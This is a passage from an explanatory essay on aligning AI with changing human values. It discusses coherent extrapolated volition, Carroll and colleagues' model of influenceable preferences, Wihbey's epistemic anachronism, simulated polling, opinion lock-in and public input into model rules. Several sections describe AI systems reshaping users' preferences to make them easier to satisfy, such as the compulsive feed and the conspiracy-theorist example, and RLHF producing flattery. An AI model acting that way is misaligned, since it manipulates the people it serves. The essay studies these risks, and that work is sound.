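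There is probably no single result to find, because what people come to want can depend on the order in which they learn things and who teaches them. One version of the carer might spend ten years among people who nursed their parents and come to see it as the best thing she ever did. Another might spend those years studying what long-term caring does to women's health and pensions, and decide that her father should have professional help. Both would know more than she does now, and both might be closer to the person she wished to be. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. He uses the term "spread" for cases where the extrapolated wish could go several ways, and says that the machine should then leave the options open. That is sensible, but it may mean the machine can do very little on personal questions.

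The developer also has to define the extrapolation. Arbital concedes that even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values. It says that if the method finds no agreement anywhere, the designers have probably defined what people want in a silly way and should think again. It also warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the one with the best-hidden flaws. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision by the programmers.

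It is also unclear who could check the result. A person from 1800 who saw America in 2000 would have found much of it horrifying, including changes that most people now regard as moral progress. Someone today who rejected whatever horrified them in the machine's plan might likewise block the moral growth that the method is meant to allow. But if nobody inspected the plan, a programming error could go unnoticed. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. That would limit the temptation to meddle, but it would give one person a veto over everybody's future, and the method includes no reason why the rest of humanity should accept that person's authority.

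Yudkowsky also worries about paternalism, at least between people. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people predict one another badly and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good. He thinks a machine calls for different precautions, and that its prediction that a person would later regret a choice with horror could sometimes override that choice. But the machine would have to be built by people with the same faults, and nobody has shown that any existing system can predict what people would conclude after years of reflection.

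A reader's comment on the Arbital page raises an objection from the philosopher Sobel. A perfected version of a person might judge her actual life hopelessly inferior and recommend death. The commenter suggests giving the improved self only the knowledge and skills that the real person could acquire with enough time. That limit would make the improved self a more useful adviser to the carer, who needs to know what someone like her could do next week.

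Arbital says that nobody should attempt coherent extrapolated volition with their first advanced AI, because it is too complicated to get right on the first try. The proposal describes an ideal, and nobody can yet test it.

### Ten weeks of music lessons

The main difficulty would remain even with better predictions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a system knows exactly how a person could change and what each version of her would value, and asks what the system should do with that knowledge.

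Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes, and a reward function scores the result. They add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The same events can therefore get different scores under different θs, so calculating a total requires first choosing which θ to use for scoring each step.

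Suppose an assistant plans the carer's free evenings for ten weeks. Her usual video feed is worth 5 a week to her and does not change her. Music lessons are worth 2 a week at first, but after three weeks she becomes someone who values them at 6. A more compulsive version of the feed is worth 3 a week at first, and after three weeks she becomes someone who values it at 8.

| Who scores the ten weeks | Usual feed | Music lessons | Compulsive feed |
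|---|---|---|---|
| Her present self | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Her self at each moment | 50 | 48 | 65 |
| Her self at the end | 50 | 60 | 80 |

In the middle row, the lessons score 2 for each of the first three weeks and 6 for each of the other seven, for a total of 48. In the bottom row, the woman who now loves music looks back and gives all ten weeks a 6.

If the choice is only between the usual feed and the lessons, her present self prefers the feed by 50 to 20. The feed also wins, by 50 to 48, if each moment is scored by the self she is at that moment. The lessons win, by 60 to 50, if each plan is scored by the self she is at the end of it. No rule is neutral, because each one gives authority to some version of her over the others.

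Even the length of the plan can determine which option scores higher. When the self at each moment does the scoring, the feed scores 5 a week, while the lessons score 6 a week minus a fixed 12 for the slow start. The totals are equal at twelve weeks, and the lessons score higher after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible selves and an irreversible change. If the changed self can be satisfied at a higher average rate, then over a long enough period this rule will always favour changing the person.

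The compulsive feed shows why that is worrying. It wins in the second and third rows because the new self is easier to please, which is also why the lessons do well there. The numbers therefore can't be used to tell an education from an addiction. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Doing so scores minus 100 at the first step, by his original standards, and plus 100 at every step after that, so the total is positive from the third step onwards. They point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

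They match these rules to existing methods, with some simplification. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time resemble the second row, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Standard RLHF resembles the third, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them, which may be one reason this training can produce flattery.

Always obeying the present self is also unsafe. A therapy chatbot whose goals were fixed by what a troubled user wanted on the first day might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts after he had begun to question them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that kept serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, a harm scored as a loss of 10 points per step for the man he had become.

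Carroll and colleagues examine eight rules. One uses the values the person would have developed without the system, another forbids any change to how those values develop, and a third is based only on the next step. Under all three, the carer stays on her usual feed. A fourth, which they devised, allows a plan only if every possible version of her would find it at least as good as having no system. If she would otherwise watch the usual feed, this rule excludes the compulsive feed, which her present self scores at 30 instead of 50, but it also excludes the lessons. The last rule treats one state of mind as the right judge, and the paper puts coherent extrapolated volition in this category. This rule would select the lessons if somebody had decided that the music lover's opinion is the one that counts.

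Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples and did not study real users. Their model also leaves out two things that matter for aspiration. It includes only selves that the person could actually become, although people may aspire to a self they can never reach. And each reward function scores actions and events but cannot directly score a change from one self to another, such as the carer becoming a music lover, as she wishes to. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

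### Two proposals from 2026

Two recent papers address what acceptable help would require. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule would often mean doing nothing. They argue that AI systems will influence people's preferences anyway, so developers should measure and limit that influence.

The proposal divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and general values. A system would estimate what is good for the person over time and pursue it within five constraints. It should avoid setting the layers against one another ("inner coherence"). The person should approve of the result afterwards ("reflective endorsement"). The system should not change her too much or too fast ("bounded influence") or make her factual beliefs less accurate ("epistemic integrity").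 When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open ("empowerment under uncertainty").

The constraints help in some ways in the ten-week example. Reflective endorsement alone would not stop the compulsive feed, because the formula uses her judgment at the end of the period, when she already likes the feed. Inner coherence might stop it if she still wanted to sleep properly or spend time with her father and the feed kept getting in the way.

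Bounded influence compares how her preferences develop with the system and under a reference plan, then adds up the differences over time. If the usual feed is the reference and we measure only how far her value for the chosen activity moves, the lessons shift it by 4 for seven weeks, a total of 28, and the compulsive feed shifts it by 5, a total of 35. A limit of 30 would allow the lessons and forbid the compulsive feed, but only because of the numbers in this example. If the compulsive feed shifted her value by 3 instead of 5, it would pass too, because the limit applies to the amount of change regardless of its direction.

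The moral judgment depends more on the choice of reference plan. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education the right comparison may be a human tutor. By that standard the lessons would hardly count as influence, while the compulsive feed still would. They also acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. Somebody therefore has to decide what a normal or decent path for this person would be, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

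*Constructive Alignment* is a theoretical sketch and reports no experiment. It doesn't specify the limits, the distance measures or how to infer the layers from behaviour. Earlier work by the same researchers gives some support to one part of it. They found that students' preferences about their education rested partly on mistaken beliefs about learning, and that these preferences changed when the students found out the beliefs were wrong.

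*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers' safety work has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and that an assistant can avoid every listed harm and still do little good. The team, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, wants AI systems to actively support human flourishing while remaining safe. Flourishing here includes health, satisfaction with life, purpose, character and close relationships.

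These goods can conflict. The carer's relationship with her father may improve while her health gets worse, and she can't work out from a general definition how much of one to give up for the other. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise the danger that a system might embed somebody else's idea of a good life. They propose letting users choose what the system aims at, which they call "consented guidance" as opposed to "technocratic imposition". One person might want an assistant that just follows instructions, and another might ask for one that holds her to her long-term plans.

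*Positive Alignment* sets out a research agenda and leaves defining and testing its targets to future work. It cites studies in which positive psychology reduced people's psychiatric symptoms, and suggests that training models towards good conduct might similarly reduce flattery and related faults. The studies were of people, so they can't show that the same holds for models. The training experiments of Tice and colleagues are more direct evidence, but they did not measure whether anyone's life went better.

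### How help differs from manipulation

Every teacher changes what pupils value, so a system isn't necessarily manipulative just because it changes what someone values. The person's later approval doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone changed by a compulsive feed would approve of it too. How the system brought about the change is better evidence of whether it manipulated the person.

The carer asked for music lessons because of a wish she already had, whereas nobody asks an app to make them more dependent on it. A teacher can also explain what she is doing and why, and the lesson will still work, perhaps better. A feed that kept the carer watching by detecting when she was too tired to stop would be much harder to defend if a notice on the screen explained this. A teacher who lies to a pupil is no longer helping her to judge for herself, even if the lie keeps her in the class. A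 developer could check each of these points without knowing who the carer will become.

A prior wish can't be strictly necessary, since good books and friends often change people in directions they never asked for, and children can't consent to most of their education. An earlier request doesn't settle everything either. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders it to forget that and help her buy some. Under consented guidance, Alice is entitled to give both instructions. The first probably deserves more weight if she is just hungry at ten at night, but the second does if she has spent months thinking about her anxious relationship with food.

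The assistant may be unable to tell which it is, but Alice could settle some of this in advance by asking for a reminder of her reasons, or for a day's delay before the assistant drops the rule. If she still wants to drop it the next day, Yudkowsky's rule for friends seems right for assistants too, and her decision should stand.

It also matters who gains when the carer stays. A music teacher whose pupil leaves after six weeks loses one fee and will usually wish him well. A company that earns money from every evening the carer spends in its app has a motive to treat her leaving as a lapse and her return as what she really wants, and it also designs the system that makes this judgment.

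## Whether models trained on the past hold back public opinion

An app that influences one carer's values may influence millions of people at once, and so the values of a whole society. Those values keep changing. For example, belief in a duty to support one's parents has weakened in much of Europe, while people talked to friends, read the news and saw how other families managed. People now have some of those conversations with AI assistants whose training text is months or years old. Wihbey (2024) argues in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* that such systems could keep returning democracies to ideas from their past.

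### Wihbey's argument

A model learns from what people have recorded, but democratic decisions often depend on things nobody has recorded yet. Wihbey, who studies news and social media, calls this mismatch "epistemic anachronism", meaning that a model's knowledge of what people think is always out of date. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) includes the term in an overview of the risks language models pose to truth.

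Wihbey describes five kinds of missing knowledge. People know more than they can put into words, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. For example, an experienced carer may sense that her father is about to fall ill but be unable to explain how she knows. People also hide opinions that others might dislike, and reveal them only once others do. They learn most of what they know from other people. Their sense of what is fair depends partly on events and the emotions those events arouse. And they reach some conclusions only by reasoning together, so a town meeting about closing a care home may end with a plan that nobody had at the start.

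If people get their news, search results and advice from models, the models will shape what they believe and want. Developers then collect those beliefs and wants as evidence of human values and train the next model to match them. Wihbey concludes that alignment would become incoherent, because AI would be aligning with itself.

Wihbey imagines a part of the United States that has lost its newspapers. Entrepreneurs start an AI news service trained on every story ever written about the area. It reads the minutes of public meetings, emails people for comments and produces fairly reliable, slightly dull articles. Residents react to the articles, and the service reports their reactions. After a few years, it becomes hard to tell what the residents would have cared about without the service. Wihbey accepts that this may still be better than no local news.

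In Wihbey's example about moderation, a platform's chatbot steps into a heated thread about immigration. The chatbot may stop abuse faster than people could. But when users argue, correct one another and defend a stranger, they show everyone watching what people think and which behaviour they will tolerate, and some of this would be lost if the chatbot stepped in. In a 2023 survey that Wihbey led, most respondents in the United States, Britain and Canada worried that such bots would misunderstand the context of a post.

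In the polling example, a new candidate does badly in a survey of simulated voters. Journalists see the result and give her less coverage, so real voters lose interest in her.

### Updates, newspapers and hidden opinions

One reply is that developers update their models, and many assistants can search the web. In Hendrix (2024), *AI and Epistemic Risk*, Wihbey said that human feedback can improve models quite a bit, but he doubted that it could cover the whole range of human experience. He also worried that AI would influence the beliefs that people feed back into it. Updates and searches give models information about events sooner, but they help less with tacit knowledge and hidden opinions, because a search engine finds only what somebody has written.

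Another reply is that newspapers, laws and schools also preserve past views. A law that makes children support their parents can outlast the opinions of the parliament that passed it. Wihbey considers this objection in the case of journalists, who have their own biases and favourite storylines, but calls it in some ways beside the point because he is asking whether machines are aligned. But to know whether AI makes democracy worse, we have to compare it with what it replaces. He could instead reply that a country's many newspapers and teachers have different blind spots, while a few models may serve most of the population.

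The claim that alignment becomes incoherent is also too strong. Teachers influence their pupils and can still learn from them what works. If an AI assistant tells a carer that two hours of paid help a day is plenty, she will still find out whether it is when she is up caring at night. Alignment becomes circular only if a model's influence outweighs what people learn from their own lives and from one another.

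Hidden opinions are harder to deal with, as a simple threshold model from sociology shows. Suppose that ten women in a village all privately think that daughters do too much of the nursing. One will say so whatever the others do. The second will say so once one other woman has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. The first woman speaks, and soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose that a second village is the same except that the second woman also waits for two others. The first woman speaks, nobody follows, and the village seems content. Until the first woman speaks, both villages leave the same public record, so an AI model trained on that record can't predict which of them is about to change.

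But the web also contains anonymous forums, where people admit things they would deny to their families or to a pollster. A model trained on those forums may represent hidden opinions better than a survey. If it told the second woman that many carers privately resent the arrangement, it could start the change that Wihbey fears it would prevent.

### Simulated survey respondents

Polling is the easiest place to test whether models lag behind public opinion, because researchers can compare the models' answers with real surveys. In "silicon sampling", researchers describe a person to a language model, ask it to answer as that person would, and combine many such answers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that in an early success, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American respondents, and its answers correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.94. According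 to *Aplaud* (2026), the polling companies YouGov and Kantar now offer synthetic survey responses.

The accuracy of simulated survey answers varies by question and by group. González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, simulated a Chilean survey and were right more than 90% of the time on questions about trust, but results differed considerably between questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

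A high score may also mean little, since a table of each group's past answers would do well on many questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) therefore compares language models with a simple predictor based only on demographic information. In *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025), random forests, an older statistical method, were slightly more accurate than language models when trained on larger sets of real answers. Language models are tempting for new questions because they don't need such answers, but Wihbey expects them to fail on those questions.

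His main evidence is *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023). The researchers asked a version of GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021, seven questions from a 2022 American survey. For each question, the model wrote 8,000 short letters to a newspaper as people of different ages, races, genders and ideologies, and scored the position each letter took. All 56,000 answers cost about $18. On issues such as abortion and the Supreme Court, the differences between the model's liberals and conservatives typically had a correlation above 0.85 with those in the survey. The model did much worse on differences by age, race and gender.

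One question was about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which happened after the training text ended. The model predicted less American support for Ukraine than the survey found and did not predict that liberals would be more supportive of American involvement. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling*, a later essay about the same work, explains that the simulated liberals mostly opposed intervention and compared it to the Iraq war.

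This is a clear example of epistemic anachronism, but it comes from asking one question of one old model that could not search the web. Many human commentators might have made the same mistake in September 2021. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) is newer and covers 84 questions, but it can't show how models handle new issues because its model's training text ended seven months after the survey results came out. The model may even have read summaries of those results.

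In a fairer test, current models and human experts would predict public opinion on an issue in the week it appears, and researchers would then poll the public. The models would need to be kept away from published polls, since looking up a poll isn't predicting. Before Germany's February 2025 election, a project described on snurb.info asked ChatGPT for the polls every day. ChatGPT's figures were broadly accurate, with large errors for some parties on some days, but it could give them only because pollsters were still surveying Germans.

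That dependence matters if simulated polls displace real ones. Schneier on Security expects AI polling to be "irresistible to campaigns, and to the media", and notes that traditional polls also have serious faults because fewer people agree to answer them. Simulated answers could reasonably fill gaps in a human survey. But if they replaced it, nobody would notice when opinion moved away from the model's predictions.

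### How far models change people's views

A model that misjudges public opinion does little harm to it unless people change their views to match its errors. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, cite experiments in which language models influenced people who wrote, searched or talked with them. In one, by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), writing with an opinionated assistant affected the writers' own views. Qiu and colleagues add that such influence need not be harmful or irreversible.

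These experiments make it plausible that assistants change opinions, but that isn't enough to support Wihbey's argument, because an assistant can persuade people of new ideas as well as old ones. For example, a campaign to pay people a wage for nursing their relatives could use an assistant to win support. Public opinion would get stuck only if assistants persuaded most people in the same direction, the effect lasted, and the resulting opinions shaped later models. Qiu and colleagues note that earlier research mostly studied how AI influences people, not how that influence feeds back into the AI, and was done largely in laboratories.

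### A theorem, a simulation and chat logs

Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They first prove a theorem about how this could happen. Suppose a group of carers wants to know how many hours of help a week an average 85-year-old needs. Each gathers her own evidence and also consults an assistant, which learns from all of them. She treats the assistant's figure as independent, but it already includes her earlier estimate, so she counts her evidence twice. The assistant then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to the others.

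Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the assistant gives to each user's stated confidence, and *b* the weight each user gives to the assistant's. Each trip from the users to the assistant and back multiplies the recycled confidence by *n* × *a* × *b*. If this product is 1 or less, everyone eventually learns the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything people learn later and the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if *a* and *b* are both above 0.1.

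The result depends heavily on how *a* changes as the group grows. If the assistant gives each of *n* users a weight of 1/*n*, the product is *b*, which stays below 1 as long as users discount what the assistant tells them even slightly. The danger therefore comes from an assistant that repeats its users' opinions as confidently as if a large group had confirmed them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust others less as a group grows, that models have sources of knowledge besides their users, and that users check facts. The theorem also concerns a quantity that people can measure, so it does not directly cover disagreements about values, such as what a daughter owes her father.

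In the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with different opinions on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Another copy played an expert, who read all their opinions and sent back a summary. The simulated people then revised their views. On each of four topics, including population decline and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In the Ginsburg run, opinions started split into two camps with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

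The participants ended near an extreme, whereas averaging their views would have brought them to the middle. But some agreement was almost guaranteed, because every participant was a copy of the same model, all consulted the same expert, and none received new information. Real carers can compare an assistant's advice with what relatives and doctors tell them, and with their own experience of bad nights.

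Qiu and colleagues then looked for narrowing in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, using about 838,000 of them from 167,000 users over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out those related to morality, politics or religion. Their measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts are far apart in the tree.

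The diversity of these value-related concepts fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also found that, on their main measure, the trend turned downward all three times the service switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was writing, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

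This is weak support for the hypothesis. A change in the trend on the day of an update suggests that the new version had some effect, but that version may have differed in many ways besides its training on recent conversations. People may also have used the newer model for different tasks. And the measure counts which concepts users mention, not what they think about them. It would treat two women who write about filial duty the same way, even if one defends it and the other is tired of it. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest randomised experiments, either by AI companies or with browser extensions that alter a chatbot's answers.

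There is better evidence that the models' own answers are too uniform. Gong and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to answer their 84 questions as a member of each of 20 groups of Americans, such as conservative white women, 20 times per group. It often gave the same answer all 20 times. When they instead asked it what percentage of the group would choose each answer, its estimates were closer to the real survey in 77% of cases, and the spread of opinion was about right. The model had learned that people in a group disagree, but its answers didn't reflect this when it answered as one member at a time.

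An assistant also talks to one person at a time. If 60% of carers in some situation would choose help at home and 40% a care home, an assistant that always recommends the more popular option gives every user defensible advice but never mentions the care home. Users would hear about it if they asked how opinion is divided. People's own ideas may also become more alike. Qiu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Anderson and colleagues on how language models make their users' creative ideas more similar.

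### When models learn from text that models wrote

Uniform answers matter more if they end up in the next training corpus. Qiu and colleagues describe "model collapse", which Shumailov and colleagues studied in 2024, as the decline in a model's performance when it learns from model-generated text. For public opinion, the main concern is the effect on minority views.

Suppose that 70% of the passages in a corpus claim that grown children owe their parents care and 30% claim that they owe nothing. Suppose post-training then makes a model favour the more common answer, turning odds of 7 to 3 into odds of 49 to 9. The model now gives the "care" answer 84% of the time. If developers train each new model only on the previous model's output, the minority view soon disappears. If half of each new corpus is the original human text, the minority view's share levels off instead.

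| Round of training | "Care" in a corpus written only by the last model | "Care" in a corpus that is half human |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 84% | 77% |
| 2 | 97% | 81% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 82% |
| After many more | 100% | 83% |

Rare views can disappear even without such a preference. Suppose one passage in 1,000 proposes paying relatives a wage, and the next model writes 1,000 passages, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the proposal. There is a 37% chance that none of them will include it. If each new model is trained only on the previous one's output, the chance that the proposal has disappeared after ten rounds is about 84%. If developers instead add the new passages to the original ones, the proposal can't disappear from the corpus, although its share may change.

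The outcome therefore depends more on whether enough human writing remains in a corpus than on whether the corpus contains AI-written text. Developers can still use crawls from before chatbots became popular, such as the April 2019 snapshot behind C4. That protects the variety of the corpus but makes Wihbey's other problem worse, because the text most certain to be human is also the oldest. Newer human writing will contain newer opinions, but some authors will have drafted theirs with an AI assistant. AI-written text also enters training data from sources other than the web, such as the WildChat chatbot logs.

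### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

If models inherit the moral blind spots of their time, perhaps they could also learn how people overcame earlier ones. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes this under the name "progress alignment". It points to the abolition of slavery and warns that a model trained on current preferences may help preserve wrongs that few people recognise today.

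The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other documents dating from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they further pretrained two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on text from that century. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past. The researchers scored each model on 19 scales using 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and views of the world.

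A second AI system then moves through the centuries and learns from each stand-in's preferences. *ProgressGym* sets it three tasks: keeping up with changing values, predicting later ones, and interacting with stand-ins whose values it also influences. The last task imitates the feedback loop that Wihbey describes.

Qiu and colleagues compared systems that simply adopt the latest values with systems that extrapolate from past trends. If support for some reform had been 20%, 30% and then 50%, a system that followed opinion would stay at 50%. A straight line through the last two figures would give 70%, and a curve through all three would give 80%. The straight-line method never came first in the experiments. When the researchers trained the systems with RLHF, the curved method predicted later values best, scoring 29.5 against 23.3 for following. With DPO, which learns from preferences without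 a separate reward model, following did best, scoring 31.7 against 30.1 for the curved method. The researchers describe these results as exploratory and far from conclusive.

The models may also be poor substitutes for historical people. Llama 3 had already been trained on a large amount of modern text, so its "13th-century" version started with some information about the next 700 years. Almost all the historical documents are in English, and few medieval peasants left any writing. Qiu and colleagues report that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent and that the texts lack cultural diversity.

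They describe the project as value-neutral because it makes no assumption about the direction of moral progress. But the prediction task gives higher scores for matching later centuries, so it treats whatever came later as progress. If a society had become crueller, a system would score higher for predicting that change.

Even a perfect record would cover only nine centuries, which leaves eight century-to-century changes from which to learn how morality develops. Older trends, such as the weakening belief in filial duty, may continue for a while, but they can reverse when circumstances change. If governments cut spending on home care, more people might conclude that families have to provide it, and some might come to see that as right. Extrapolating from earlier surveys would miss this shift, much as GPT-3.5 failed to predict American liberals' support for Ukraine.

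Even an accurate forecast of public opinion would not give people a reason to adopt the predicted view. The people who campaigned against slavery gave reasons why it was wrong, which others could examine. A prediction that most Germans will reject the duty to parents by 2050 gives a German daughter no reason to reject it now. If assistants nevertheless began to advise people based on such predictions, the predictions would be more likely to come true, and it would be hard to tell afterwards whether Germans would have changed their minds without that advice.

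## What happens when the public helps set a model's values

A developer can ask people how an assistant should behave instead of predicting what they will come to value. Several developers and research groups have done this since 2023. The public's influence depends mostly on who writes the questions and what the developer does with the answers.

### Who writes the rules now

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from research, safety, legal and other departments approve the final text. The document has changed a great deal since the first version in 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update of 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises.

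The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb, come first, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then those from users. Most of the other rules are defaults, which apply until someone changes them. A user can make ChatGPT's tone blunter by writing bluntly, but has to ask it outright to stop being objective. OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality "at a very broad level". But OpenAI already makes many such judgements when it chooses the defaults, since many users will never change them.

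Anthropic trains its models with a written constitution, which an AI system uses to judge answers. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) criticise this approach for reducing the world's variety to instructions such as choosing the response least likely to offend "a non-western audience". That audience would include women in both Chengdu and Lagos. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, again written mainly by its own staff.

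Some governments also set rules. Since 2023 China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public, but it gives those that want federal contracts a reason to adjust their models. Unlike people in China, Americans can vote out a leader whose rules they dislike.

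### A public constitution and a map of values

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a model on a constitution that members of the public had helped write. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes the participants as a thousand representative Americans. They used a website called Polis to propose statements about how an AI system should behave and to vote on each other's proposals.

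*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) explains that this method favours statements with support across different groups of voters over those with the most votes. Suppose that 800 participants usually vote one way and 200 another. A statement that wins 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one gets 760 votes, while one that wins 70% of each gets 700. The method would prefer the second, so the large group can't outvote the small one every time.

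In Anthropic's tests, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own, and did about as well on language and maths. The tests don't show whether the participants would have recognised their values in the model's answers. The trial did not oblige Anthropic to adopt the public's principles, though the company later added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

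Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the statements that emerged from the trial, such as that the AI should always do the right thing and that it should not give advice. Two others are in tension, since the AI is supposed to correct historical injustices but also to stay unbiased and state only proven facts. Vague statements get broad support in this kind of vote because people who disagree can each read their own view into them. The system that applies the constitution then has to interpret them, which leaves much of the choice to the developer.

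With support from an OpenAI programme, Klingefjord and colleagues designed a rival method and tried it with 500 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

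GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. When people answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then summarised each person's value as a short list of things to look out for. One participant might want the chatbot to look for older people in the girl's life who could give her perspective, and another for ways to let her choose without pressure. Of the participants, 97% arrived at such a list.

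GPT-4 next wrote stories in which an imaginary person moved from one of these values to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. For example, participants judged it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to hand them a list of different viewpoints. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, and a typical participant spent 15 minutes taking part.

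The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method Google developed to rank web pages. Suppose participants judge value B wiser than A, and value C wiser than B. In a simple version, every value starts with a score of 1 and passes 85% of its total to the value judged wiser than it. A ends with 1, B with 1.85 and C with 2.57. B and C were each judged wiser than only one other value, but C scores higher because B had itself been judged wiser than A.

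Among participants who had had an abortion or considered one, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. The evidence is weak, because it concerns one value on one question, and only 22% of the 60 relevant conversations produced that value.

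Participants liked the process. After seeing where their own value ended up, 89% thought its position was fair, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. On questions about legitimacy, the moral graph scored higher than two Polis trials that the researchers ran for comparison. But the researchers were testing their own method, and GPT-4 wrote its stories to make each change of values look like progress. Some participants may have been judging the story more than the values. The researchers could have checked this by also telling each story in reverse, with the person moving from the second value back to the first. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study can't show how an assistant based on it would behave.

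### What OpenAI did with a thousand opinions

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort to compare the Model Spec with public opinion. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 possible user requests, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. A model had written three of the four answers to represent different opinions.

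OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers, random guessing would have matched participants 50% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had also learned from human preferences in its earlier training, so part of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

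Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. The disagreements were mostly about politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers then assessed the proposals and considered matters that participants had not weighed, such as whether a looser rule might allow mass political manipulation. That is a good reason for caution, but participants never got to hear it and reconsider. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

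Erotica for adults was one of the contested subjects. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists it, along with tailored political content, among the preferences that OpenAI declined or postponed in August 2025. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that seven weeks later the company said it would allow erotica for adults, and that Altman, its chief executive, defended the decision against critics. OpenAI made both decisions itself, and the survey was only one of the things it considered.

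OpenAI also collected the reasons behind people's rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 criteria for judging the answers to 986 of the requests. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each request from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. The researchers published the full set and a shorter one with up to four popular, compatible criteria per request.

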